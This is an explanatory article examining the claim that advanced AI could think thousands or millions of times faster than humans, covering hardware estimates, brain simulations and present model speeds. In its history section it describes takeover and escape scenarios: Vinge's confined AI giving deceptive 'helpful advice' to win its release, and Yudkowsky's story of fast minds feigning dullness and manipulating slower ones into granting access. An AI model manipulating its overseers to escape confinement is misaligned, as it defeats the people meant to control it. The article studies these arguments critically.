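# AI that thinks much faster than humans: the speed premise in existential risk arguments

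## What it means for an AI to think faster than a human

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. For several decades some researchers have argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses one. Many of their arguments include the premise that a future AI will reason at least as well as people do, and many times faster.

*The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a recent version of the speed argument. The institute is a nonprofit that expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with methods like today's. Its argument starts with general AI, which can do the whole range of cognitive work that people do. Computers already do many narrow tasks much faster than people, and the institute sees no reason for that advantage to disappear once a system can do the rest too. The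 danger it describes would come from a later system that surpasses humans in all capacities, not from today's chatbots, so neither the mistakes nor the fast output of current models settles whether the premise is true.

Looser versions are common. The LessWrong post *Are speed superintelligences feasible for modern ML* responds to the suggestion, which its author has often heard, that a superintelligence could dominate humans by thinking a thousand or a million times faster. This suggestion combines separate assumptions that the AI has human-level generality, that it thinks much faster than humans, and that such speed would make it dangerous. Any one of these could be false even if the others are true.

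Speed is separate from generality. A pocket calculator does arithmetic faster than any person, but it poses no threat because it can do little else. A general system might have no speed advantage. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) mentions a human-equivalent machine that thinks more slowly than a person because its hardware is weak, though he calls the idea far-fetched. A system that is both general and fast might still have harmless goals, or too little access to the world to do much damage.

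Readers can easily assume that a much faster AI would be dangerous. In *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch recommends showing people footage of a crowd that hardly seems to move, to suggest how humans would look to a very fast AI. Critch had tried the comparison on about 30 people, half of them with the video, and found that it made them more thoughtful about what could go wrong. Commenters objected that a processor running 100 times faster does not let its owner act 100 times faster in the physical world. Critch had already granted that speed is neither necessary nor sufficient for catastrophe, but held that it matters a great deal in many scenarios. That seems right, since the footage makes a large speed difference vivid but does not show that it would lead to catastrophe.

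### The speed multiplier

The speed multiplier is how many times faster than a human a system does the same thinking. Subjective time is the amount of human-equivalent thinking the system gets through in a given stretch of calendar time. (The word "subjective" does not imply that the system experiences anything.) The conversion is a single multiplication:

subjective time = speed multiplier × calendar time

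| Speed multiplier | Subjective time in one calendar day | Subjective time in one calendar year | Calendar time for one year of human thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 days | 10 years | about 5 weeks |
| 100 | 100 days, a little over 3 months | 100 years | about 3 days and 16 hours |
| 10,000 | about 27 years | 10,000 years | about 53 minutes |

These figures are based on clock hours, but people work for only some of those hours. A full-time employee works roughly 2,000 hours a year, while a machine that never stops runs for about 8,760. Even at a multiplier of 1, the machine does more than four working years of thinking in each calendar year, and at 100 it does nearly 440.

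The harder part of the definition is "the same thinking". Language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce text one token at a time, and a token is about three quarters of an English word. The rate at which they produce tokens doesn't give the speed multiplier directly, because it measures only output. Suppose a person needs 15 minutes to think through and write a 300-word answer, and a model that produces 100 tokens per second writes 300 words in four seconds. The model looks 225 times faster. But if it must first write out fifty times as much working to reach an equally good answer, it takes about 200 seconds, and the multiplier drops to between four and five. If it never reaches an equally good answer, it has no multiplier on that task.

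### One fast mind and a million copies

The standard vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which distinguishes three forms that a superhuman intellect could take. A speed superintelligence can do "all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", with "much" meaning something like several orders of magnitude. A system that thinks ten times faster than a human would therefore not qualify, even though it could do a decade of human thinking in a year. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

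Bostrom's simplest example of speed superintelligence is a whole brain emulation, a working software copy of a human brain, on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, since four hours would be equivalent to about four and a half years. Bostrom also imagines such a mind watching a friend's dropped teacup fall toward the carpet over several hours. That is somewhat too long, because a one-metre fall takes just under half a second, which would seem like about 75 minutes at that speed.

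Bostrom illustrates the collective form with MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in every 10 billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. The quality form is harder to picture because nobody has met an example, so Bostrom illustrates it with the gap between humans and chimpanzees, dolphins or elephants. The blog Wait But Why uses the same comparison to separate quality from speed. Even with a brain running thousands of times faster, a chimpanzee could not learn in a decade to assemble an intricate model with a set of custom tools, which a human can do in a few hours.

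A million copies of a human-level AI running at human speed and one copy running at a million times human speed both complete a million years of thinking in a calendar year. The fast copy has an advantage when the work is serial, meaning that each step needs the result of the one before. If a problem has ten such steps and each takes a good mathematician a month, the million copies need ten months, and adding more copies would not help. The fast copy finishes in about 26 seconds. Parallel work, such as checking a million unrelated documents, can be divided among the million copies, and the fast copy takes the same time to check them one after another.

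*Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a 2014 online reading group on Bostrom's book, draws the same conclusion on a smaller scale. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one. A group also needs work that can be split up, spends effort on communication, and has no member as fast as the sped-up individual. The notes suggest that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group at anything, then raise the counterexample that groups bring together different knowledge and approaches. They reply that one fast system could try varied approaches at different times. That works if the system can vary its approach, which is not obvious for a mind with fixed blind spots.

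People disagree about how much a group gains from being bigger. In the discussion under the notes, one commenter objected to MegaEarth that the world may now have 1,000 or 10,000 times as many composers as in Mozart's day, but has not produced a thousand Mozarts. The commenter blamed organization, since a research community can absorb only so much new work. Others replied that earlier generations had made the easy discoveries. If organization is the limit, a million copies may waste much of their effort, while a single fast mind would avoid this problem because it has no colleagues to keep up with. Harder discoveries would slow both. One participant noted that no readily available evidence would settle the question, and nobody in the thread supplied any.

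Bostrom thinks it matters little in the long run which form of superintelligence comes first, because any of the three could develop the technology to create the others sooner than humans could. On this view, a mind that is only faster than ours could lead to the other two forms. But this assumes that a fast human-level mind could invent a better kind of mind. Extra time would not let a chimpanzee do that, though humans presumably could, given that they are already building AI.

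### How the idea developed

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician Irving John Good, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that such a machine could design better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, in which each improvement brings the next one sooner. Speed plays a minor part in this argument. Good expected computers to have perhaps a million-fold advantage over the brain in pulse rate, but still thought that an ultraintelligent machine would need to be "ultraparallel" (passage reproduced on the quotation site organism.earth). The paper opens with nearly the reverse of today's worry, claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good thought it more likely than not that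 someone would build one before 2000.

Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the clearest early argument that an AI could defeat human control through speed alone, without being cleverer than people. Others had proposed keeping a superhuman AI locked in and using only its answers. Vinge asked readers to imagine themselves as the prisoner, confined to a house with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of their own time, he argued, they could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to their release. Vinge nevertheless called fast human-level thinking only "weak superhumanity". He thought "strong superhumanity", a mind different in kind, was a better guide to the future, because a dog's mind would still be a dog's mind however fast it ran.

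Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is a short story in which humans think much faster than the aliens who contact them. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to change brightness, one every second. Over a month and a half, the changes add up to about four million bits, which form a picture. The next picture comes ten years later, and physicists spend the wait working out what sort of universe the pictures show. The third picture forces a major change to their theory, but by the fifth they can predict almost exactly what will arrive. Over the following millennia, people conclude that the aliens are not very bright, that Earth is a simulation on the aliens' computer, and that humans should play dumb. Eventually they talk the aliens into giving them internet access and get an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials that arrive in the mail, which gives them nanomachines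 in the aliens' world. The events from the first exchange of messages to the end take three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans.

That is a multiplier of about 60 billion, six million times the largest in the table above. The humans are also cleverer than the aliens, a point made in the story's last line, and they are a whole civilization, so the story combines all three of Bostrom's forms. Yudkowsky's stated moral is about evidence, namely that even Einstein came nowhere near extracting everything the available data could reveal. A commenter on *That Alien Message—The Animation*, a video adaptation, called the story a poor analogy for AI risk but a fairly reasonable aid to seeing why vastly superhuman AIs with the wrong goals would be a problem. The story is close to useless for judging what speed does by itself, because it doesn't hold the other advantages fixed.

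Bostrom's book, six years later, distinguished these ideas. It also no longer predicted specific dates. Bostrom wrote that the argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near, and said only that superintelligence seemed somewhat likely to arrive within the century.

The most recent statement of this argument is *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that physics permits geniuses who think tens of thousands of times faster than humans, perhaps millions or billions, and who never sleep and can copy themselves. The lowest figure comes from comparing transistors with neurons. Improvements in the quality of thought would add to the advantage in speed. They also argue that strong superiority on only one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage, citing the Spanish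 conquistadors, who had no better brains than the people they conquered. The conquistadors did not think faster either, so the example supports the general point but provides little evidence about speed.

These arguments are all thought experiments. Bostrom observes that people have long experience with groups of human-level minds but no experience with such minds running at very different speeds.

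### Thinking speed, AI progress and social change

"Fast AI" can refer to how fast a system thinks, how fast AI improves, or how fast society changes as a result. Only the speed multiplier measures thinking speed. Bostrom discusses the rate of improvement in a separate chapter, on how long it would take to get from human-level AI to radical superintelligence. Someone could expect that transition to be slow and still expect each system along the way to think very quickly.

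Thinking speed is easy to confuse with the rate of AI progress, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses both within a few paragraphs. It notes that transistors switch far faster than neurons fire, which bears on thinking speed. It also notes that within about a year, AI went from never winning a Go match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. That example is about progress, and it would be just as true if the programs had taken a week over every move. A system could also think 10,000 times faster than a human for years without getting any better.

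The pace of social change is also distinct from the speed at which an AI thinks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses the prospect of "a century in a decade", a tenfold acceleration of history. This would not require any single AI to think ten times faster than a person, because very many AIs working at human speed might bring it about if enough of the work can be done in parallel. An AI that thought 10,000 times faster than a person would not make history run 10,000 times faster, because elections, harvests and clinical trials would still take as long as they do now.

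## The hardware argument for very fast minds

The usual argument for large speed multipliers compares the components of brains and computers. A neuron, the brain's basic signalling cell, sends at most a few hundred electrical pulses a second. A transistor, the electronic switch used in computer chips, can switch billions of times a second. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that transistors are at least ten million times faster than neurons, but concedes that they are currently far less energy efficient.

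Signals also travel faster in machines than in brains. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) analyses a hypothetical economy in which software copies of human brains do most of the work. In the chapter *Scales*, Hanson writes that signals travel along nerve fibres at 0.5 to 120 metres per second. Signals on circuit boards travel at about half the speed of light, one million to 300 million times faster.

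A machine that thought ten million times faster than a human could do a year of human thinking in about three seconds. But one flip of a switch does much less than a neuron's spike, let alone a thought, so the argument requires an estimate of how many flips it takes to do what a neuron does.

### From ten million to ten thousand

Yudkowsky and Soares make such an estimate in their online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. They take a fast neuron to fire 100 times a second and a transistor to switch at least a billion times a second. They then allow 1,000 transistor operations, one after another, for each spike:

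(1,000,000,000 ÷ 100) ÷ 1,000 = 10,000

Yudkowsky and Soares start with a deliberately crude machine that treats each neuron as either firing or not at any moment. Transistors could store the state of every neuron, and fixed circuits could work out the next state from the current one. Such a machine would run at the speed of its transistors, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it could do a brain's work, because real spikes vary in strength and timing and a machine with fixed rules could not learn. They therefore make the task harder by supposing that representing one neuron's state takes hundreds of transistors, and that these must change 1,000 times in sequence during each spike, because 999 interactions along the way alter the signal and each affects the next. They regard these assumptions as very generous.

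The figure of 1,000 operations covers the information in a spike. Yudkowsky and Soares say it does not predict what it would take to simulate a neuron down to its neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between cells. It also leaves out the computation that determines whether the neuron fires. They know of no scientific consensus on how large that computation is, though they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand flips in series. The multiplier of 10,000 therefore depends on an informed guess about the least understood step. If that computation took 100,000 flips in series, the multiplier would drop to 100.

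Hanson includes the firing decision and still gets a larger multiplier. Real neurons seem to need at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits he cites switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second, about ten billion times faster. If a program could compute one firing in 10,000 cycles of such a circuit, the simulated brain would run a million times faster than a real one. Hanson allows ten times as many steps per firing as Yudkowsky and Soares but gets a multiplier 100 times higher, mainly because he starts from the fastest known switches instead of ordinary chips. Neither step count comes from a working model of a neuron.

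### Why the longest chain of steps matters

Both estimates count steps in series. The serial depth of a computation is the number of steps in its longest serial chain. Total computation counts every step, including those that can happen side by side. If a computation has depth D and W steps in total, each step takes time t, and the machine can do P steps at once, then two limits apply:

time ≥ D × t

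time ≥ (W ÷ P) × t

More hardware raises P, which lowers the second limit but doesn't change the first, the computation's depth. With enough hardware, only depth limits how fast the computation can finish.

Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, and simulating it means multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. That takes 1,000 multiplications and 999 additions. But the multiplications can all happen at once, and the results can be added in pairs, reducing 1,000 numbers to 500, then 250, and to a single total after ten rounds. The nearly 2,000 operations therefore have a depth of only 11 sequential steps. At ten clock cycles per operation, a chip with enough circuits would need about 110 cycles. A more realistic model, with the neuron's branches simulated separately, would require far more operations, but many of them could also run in parallel.

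The brain's slowness suggests that human thinking is shallow in this sense. If a neuron needs 20 milliseconds to react, a signal can pass through at most about 50 neurons per second. Anything a person can work out in ten seconds takes no more than about 500 reactions in sequence, however many billions of neurons take part. This is good evidence that human-style thinking could run much faster on suitable hardware. The same reasoning is also a reply to a common objection to the 10,000 figure, that a spike does far more computing than 1,000 transistor operations could. Extra computation slows a machine down only if it adds to the longest chain or the machine lacks the hardware to do it in parallel.

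However, an AI may need more serial steps than the brain to solve the same problem. A large language model passes each token through about 100 layers in order, and each new token depends on the ones before it. If it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, the chain is about 100,000 layers long. Even if each layer takes much less time than a neuron's reaction, the longer chain reduces the AI's overall speed advantage.

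### What slows real machines down

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, the AI researcher Ege Erdil objects to the whole comparison because almost nothing useful finishes in one tick of a chip's clock. Erdil's example is the A100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) used to run AI models, whose clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second. Fetching data from the nearest on-chip memory takes about 30 ticks, and from the next level 200 to 350. The smallest matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. A multiplication large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds.

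A language model needs about 200 of these multiplications in a row for each token, so Erdil estimates a minimum of 20 milliseconds per token, during which the clock ticks 28 million times. Hanson allows the same 20 milliseconds for a single neuron to react. Producing a token takes much more work than one neuron's reaction, but the example shows that clock rate is a poor guide to how fast a system completes a useful step. Newer systems are faster than Erdil's minimum, but they also have to fetch data and work through layers in order.

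Erdil prefers to compare total arithmetic per second. This is a sensible measure of how much thought machines could produce altogether, but not of how fast any one of them thinks.

Human thinking speed is equally hard to infer from the brain's parts. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, while the senses gather about a billion. They consider the gap unexplained.

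Brain simulations show the same problem on a larger scale. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), Lu, Du and colleagues simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,012 GPUs. Each second of brain activity took 65 to 119 seconds to compute, depending on how often the neurons fired. The simulation was this slow even though it left out learning and gave each neuron at most about 1,000 connections on average, while real neurons can have 10,000. Switching rates alone would suggest a machine tens of millions of times faster than a brain, since the chips ran at 1.1 billion cycles a second and the neurons fired 7 to 30 times a second on average. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes an earlier IBM simulation of 65 billion neurons that ran 388 times slower than real time.

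Lu and colleagues blame memory access and communication. Wang and Aimone's (2024) commentary on their work, *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, explains that updating each neuron is fairly easy, but passing signals between neurons soon becomes harder. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* likewise names memory capacity and the connections between processors as the main hardware limits for simulating mammal brains, ahead of processing power.

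The largest recent simulation has the same difficulty. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, on 11.2 million processor cores. The average message between processes was 357 bytes. The team calculated that messages this small would use about 4.4% of a network link's capacity, because links reach full speed with messages of several thousand bytes. They had to bundle messages and send some ahead of time to keep the processors busy.

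All of these simulations used general-purpose machines, which keep a description of the brain in memory and move data to update it. A machine can avoid much of this data movement by giving each neuron its own circuit. In *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware*, Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues (2024) did this with BrainScaleS-1, a silicon wafer whose circuits physically imitate neurons. The wafer typically runs 10,000 times faster than biology, the same multiplier that Yudkowsky and Soares derive, even though its chip technology dates from 1999. It took 53 minutes to simulate more than a year of activity in a network of 7,712 neurons.

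That is the best evidence that neuron-like hardware can run at such speeds, but the network did no thinking, and scaling it up would be difficult. Schmidt and colleagues had to shrink a model of 80,000 neurons to fit it on the wafer, which holds about 43 million synapses. At that density, 100 trillion synapses would need more than two million wafers. Those wafers would draw over 4 gigawatts at the team's worst-case figure of 2 kilowatts per system, not counting links between wafers. Newer chips could do much better, but the smaller successor system described in *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022) runs at 1,000 times biological speed, a tenth of the older system's rate.

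### Heat and distance

Two further limits apply even to ideal hardware. Unless the hardware becomes more efficient, doing the same computation faster takes at least proportionally more power, all of which turns into heat. Signals also have less time to cross the machine when the mind runs faster.

The table below scales up both limits. It uses Hanson's 20-millisecond reaction time and signals that travel at half the speed of light. The power figures start from Erdil's comparison, in which the brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 arithmetic operations per second on 20 watts, and an H100 GPU matches that rate on 700 watts.

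| Speed multiplier | Time for one neuron reaction | Distance a signal covers in that time | Power at the brain's efficiency | Power at the H100's efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 20 microseconds | 3 km | 20 kilowatts | 700 kilowatts |
| 10,000 | 2 microseconds | 300 m | 200 kilowatts | 7 megawatts |
| 1 million | 20 nanoseconds | 3 m | 20 megawatts | 700 megawatts |
| 1 billion | 20 picoseconds | 3 mm | 20 gigawatts | 700 gigawatts |

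At 10,000 times human speed, neither limit looks prohibitive, since the machine could fill a large building and draw a few megawatts. At a million times, hardware drawing at least 20 megawatts would have to fit within a few metres for signals to cross it in one reaction time. At a billion times, the same machine would have to be a few millimetres across. The power figures are rough because nobody knows how many operations a brain performs, and the last column assumes that data reaches the chips without delay.

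Better hardware would relax these limits, but people disagree about how much better it can get. *Brain Efficiency*, a long analysis on LessWrong, estimates that the brain uses at most about ten times the physical minimum energy for sending signals through its wiring layout. If that is right, conventional electronics would need a better layout to save a lot of energy on signalling. Hanson expects emulations to run on reversible hardware, which recovers energy that ordinary chips lose as heat, and to use much less energy than a brain at the same speed. *Brain Efficiency* considers reversible signalling impractical for the foreseeable future because in electronic wires it would need superconductors.

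In the discussion under Erdil's post, a commenter who works on AI chips proposed giving every connection in a network its own multiplication circuit. For a model with 175 billion connections, this would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100, and the commenter calculated that it would run one to two million times faster than a brain. Another participant objected that a brain-scale version, with 10^15 circuits, would cover about two square kilometres. Light could cross it only about 300,000 times a second, which is 300 times the brain's rate on the commenter's own assumptions. The commenter replied that designers would spread the circuits over thousands of chips joined by optical links. Each chip could then keep its fast clock, but a signal crossing the whole machine would take just as long. The commenter also doubted that anyone would build the design, because slower systems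 that share hardware would earn more from the same silicon.

### What speed costs

Hanson argues that brain emulations, or "ems", could buy speed. Because the brain works in parallel, an em can run faster by using more processors, each of which handles fewer neurons. Over a wide range, twice the speed costs about twice as much. Hanson calls the top of this range the "top cheap" speed and puts it at a million times human speed or more, provided that energy and cooling are cheap enough. In *Fast Em Bosses*, a blog post, he adds that costs would then rise more steeply, and without limit as speed approached a maximum of perhaps a billion times human speed. Memory costs are an exception to the proportional rule. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* points out that a slow em needs about as much memory as a fast one, so slowing down eventually stops saving money.

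Where hardware cost rises in proportion to speed, a year of thinking costs the same at any speed. An em at 1,000 times human speed rents 1,000 times as much hardware but finishes the year's thinking in under nine hours. Ems therefore save no money per thought by running slowly, so Hanson has to explain their typical speeds by what they would use speed for. He expects most ems to run within a factor of four of 1,000 times human speed.

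Ems much slower than 1,000 times human speed would have trouble keeping up with their economy, which Hanson expects to double every few weeks. At that speed, a 40-year career takes about two weeks. A slower em's job would change before its career ended.

Ems much faster than that would have trouble talking to one another. Conversation feels natural when the signal delay is shorter than the speakers' reaction time, so ems running at 1,000 times human speed would need to be within 15 kilometres of each other, about the size of a city. The distance shrinks to 1.5 kilometres at 10,000 times human speed and to 15 metres at a million times. Hanson therefore thinks that typical speeds may slowly fall as em cities grow (chapter *Variations*). He expects the first ems to run at close to human speed.

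Some jobs would justify other speeds. An em that controls a machine only needs to react as fast as the machine can move. Managers and programmers would run faster, because one fast mind can coordinate work that would otherwise need a team, and a fast negotiator can out-think a slow one. But Hanson rejects the idea that ems would generally run as fast as physics allows. In *Henson On Ems*, his reply to a writer who expected this, he argues that running a million times faster should cost a million times more, which ems might be unable to afford.

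The reasoning about cost should apply to any AI whose work is highly parallel. The figure of 1,000 applies much less widely, because it depends on a competitive economy of human-like minds that live in cities and need to talk to each other. An AI working alone would not need to be within 15 kilometres of other minds. Hanson also assumes that emulations arrive when other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability. That order now looks unlikely, since the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human brain emulation a few decades away, and AI built by other methods has advanced much faster.

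### Possible speeds and likely speeds

Known physics does not appear to rule out human-level thinking at 10,000 times human speed. A million-fold speedup also seems possible, if engineers can pack the hardware closely enough and remove the heat. A billion-fold speedup would require components far smaller and more efficient than today's. All these figures assume that someone finds a way for a machine to think at a human level without needing many more sequential steps than the brain.

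How fast the machines people actually build will be depends on engineering and money. Machines that share processors among many users and fetch data from memory run much slower than they could, but they cost less. Developers could recover some of the lost speed with specialized hardware, but they would need a use for a faster mind that justified the expense.

AI has not always been faster than people when it first matched them. A commenter under Erdil's post gave the example of chess. In 1997 Deep Blue was about as strong as the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it needed a supercomputer. Programs on ordinary computers could match the best humans only by taking orders of magnitude more time. Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about what transistors allow, the first AI that matches people in all areas could run at ten times human speed, or more slowly than a human.

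## How fast present AI systems think and work

Today's leading AI systems are language models, which write much faster than people can talk. Their speed of thought is harder to measure. Tokens per second are easy to count, but the rate depends largely on how quickly hardware can move data. A model that writes 200 times faster than a person speaks may also finish a job only a few times sooner than a person would, or fail to finish it.

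### Why tokens take time

A language model chooses each token on the basis of all the tokens before it, including those it has just written, so it has to finish the tenth token before it can settle the eleventh. (Reading is quicker. A whole prompt is available from the start, so the model can process its tokens in parallel.)

Each token also requires the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. Cerebras (2026), a chip company, explains in an account of its work for OpenAI that a GPU's processor and the memory holding the weights are on separate chips. The weights have to cross from one to the other for every token. Many models use only some of their weights on any given token, called the active weights, and these set a minimum time:

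time per token ≥ bytes of active weights ÷ memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the processor can read from memory. Suppose a model has 100 gigabytes of active weights, which the processor must read for each token, and the hardware reads 4 terabytes per second. Each token then takes at least 25 milliseconds, so the model can write at most 40 tokens per second. A processor with faster arithmetic would not help, because it would spend the time saved waiting for data.

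Splitting the model across several chips speeds it up, but only to a point. Eight such chips could each read an eighth of the weights in about 3.1 milliseconds, but they would have to exchange results after every layer. If the model has 100 layers and each exchange takes 20 microseconds, the exchanges add 2 milliseconds, and the model writes just under 200 tokens per second. With 16 chips, the reading time drops to about 1.6 milliseconds, but if each exchange takes 40 microseconds, the total time per token rises from 5.1 to 5.6 milliseconds. These numbers are invented, but Cerebras describes the same effect on real GPU clusters, where adding hardware eventually makes a model slower.

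Developers can partly get around the minimum time per token with speculative decoding. A small, quick model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If it accepts four, it has produced four tokens for one reading of its weights. Longer drafts are more likely to contain a wrong guess, and the work on rejected tokens is wasted.

### Batching and the price of speed

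A company that serves many users can use batching, which means reading the weights once and using them to generate a token in each of, say, 50 conversations. In the single-chip example, batching would raise total output from 40 tokens per second to as many as 2,000, although each user would still get at most 40. Large batches also slow each user's output somewhat, because every conversation adds arithmetic and has its own stored context for the processor to read.

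Some companies now let customers pay for more speed. In early 2026 Anthropic introduced a fast mode for its model Claude Opus 4.6. The software engineer Sean Goedecke writes in *Two different tricks for fast LLM inference* that it raised output from about 65 tokens per second to about 170, for six times the price. He guesses that Anthropic used smaller batches of requests, so that customers don't wait for a batch to fill. A reader pointed out that this wait delays only the first token, and that later tokens come faster because a smaller batch needs less arithmetic. Another reader thought more aggressive speculative decoding could explain both the speed and the price. Anthropic has not advertised the details, so the mechanism remains uncertain.

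Under Hanson's rule for brain emulations, a year of thinking costs the same at any speed. Anthropic's customers, however, paid six times as much per token for a fast mode with about 2.5 times the speed. This suggests that speed on shared GPUs costs more than Hanson's rule implies, although prices include profit and fast modes may attract customers who will pay a lot.

### Fast-memory chips

Manufacturers normally cut a silicon wafer into dozens of chips. Cerebras uses the whole wafer as one chip, with 44 gigabytes of memory spread among its 900,000 processor cores. Together, the cores can read 21 petabytes per second, so they can read the entire memory in about 2 microseconds. At 4 terabytes per second, reading the same amount of data would take 11 milliseconds.

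OpenAI first used this hardware for GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a coding model that wrote more than 1,000 tokens per second but was less capable than the standard GPT-5.3-Codex. Goedecke tried it and didn't find it useful. He spent most of his time with a coding agent dealing with its mistakes, so he thought that six times the speed would not be worth it if the model also made 20% more mistakes.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced a service without that drawback in *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026). It runs GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most capable model, at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the Standard rate. Cerebras says the weights, numerical precision and reasoning settings are the same as on OpenAI's ordinary service. The model is too large for one wafer, so each wafer holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next. OpenAI offered the mode to selected customers as a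 limited preview.

At 750 tokens per second, each token takes 1.3 milliseconds, about a fifteenth of the 20-millisecond minimum that Erdil estimated for GPUs. Reading the weights can take only a small part of this time, because even if the model filled 50 wafers, reading them one after another would take about a tenth of a millisecond. The rest presumably goes to arithmetic and to moving results within and between wafers, so faster memory alone would now increase the speed very little.

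A person speaking at 150 words per minute produces the equivalent of 200 tokens per minute, or 3.3 per second. The table compares this rate with those of the models above. The Standard figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is 750 divided by 14.

| Speaker or system | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Multiple of speaking speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person speaking | 3.3 | 150 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Standard | about 54 | about 2,400 | 16 |
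| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | about 65 | about 2,900 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | about 170 | about 7,700 | 51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | up to 33,750 | 225 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,000 | over 45,000 | over 300 |

The ratio depends on which human activity is used for comparison. Ultrafast writes about 280 times faster than an advanced typist, 225 times faster than a person speaks, and about 140 times faster than a typical adult reads.

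### Writing speed and thinking speed

None of these ratios is a speed multiplier, because speaking, typing and reading are only loosely related to thinking. Zheng and Meister tried to measure human throughput more generally, and estimated it at 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. They count only information that makes a difference to the task, so when a typist copies a manuscript, they count the text but not how hard the typist hits the keys. An advanced typist types about 10 characters per second, and English is predictable enough that each character carries only about one bit.

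The rate stays low even when people barely move, so slow fingers don't explain it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and then solves it. A recent record holder took in the arrangement, which contains about 65 bits, in 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits per second. The record for memorizing a shuffled deck of cards works out to about 18 bits per second. People also seem to deliberate about one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, though considering them all at once would give them a large advantage.

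The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the estimated limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they believe carries most of a person's information. Xie and Alanwar (2026) report this objection in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, but still use the figure for language and deliberate choice. Sauerbrei himself called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). The dispute therefore matters more for comparing people with robots than for comparing them with language models.

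Even for speech, estimates of the information rate differ by a factor of three. Zheng and Meister list an estimate of 39 bits per second, which covers 17 languages. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) used a language model to estimate how predictable each word was in recorded English conversations, and found about 13 bits per second.

Ultrafast produces about 2,800 bits per second by the measure Zheng and Meister apply to typing, or 280 times the human figure. They predicted that machines would reach "cognition at kilobits/s", and machines' output has already reached that rate. In some fast games, programs' speed gives them such a large advantage that people restrict it. According to Zheng and Meister, programs may play the strategy game StarCraft against humans in tournaments only if they are limited to a rate of actions that a person could keep up.

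But throughput tells us almost nothing about how much thinking went into the output. The typist in the example is only copying. Suppose a mathematician spends a month, about 160 working hours, finding a proof that takes 10,000 words to write down. By the same measure, the mathematician's throughput is less than a tenth of a bit per second, and a typist who copies out the finished proof has a throughput more than 100 times higher.

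Token counts have a similar weakness. A model may need only a few tokens to recall a fact that would take a person an hour to find, but thousands to work out something a person would see at a glance.

### Whole tasks

Comparing how long a whole task takes is more informative. Cerebras did this for the standard and Ultrafast versions of GPT-5.6 Sol. On a sample of professional tasks from the GDP-Val test, including legal, financial and engineering work, Ultrafast was 5.6 times faster. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic problems, it was 6.9 times faster. Cerebras sells the hardware and chose the comparison, so these figures probably don't understate the benefit, but both are less than half the advertised 14 times.

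Part of the gap comes from steps that don't involve writing tokens, such as running code or opening files. If token production became 14 times faster throughout the GDP-Val tasks, the other steps must have taken about 12% of the original time, and even a model that produced tokens instantly would have finished only about nine times faster. But writing takes up most of the time on the exam questions, and the speedup there was still only 6.9 times. This suggests that 14 is closer to a peak than to a typical speedup.

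The main source for speed comparisons between AI and people is METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI agents, models that can use tools and work through many steps, are "typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete successfully". Agents write code faster than people do, but METR attributes much of their advantage to taking fewer steps. They look up less and often write a program in one go where a person would build it bit by bit.

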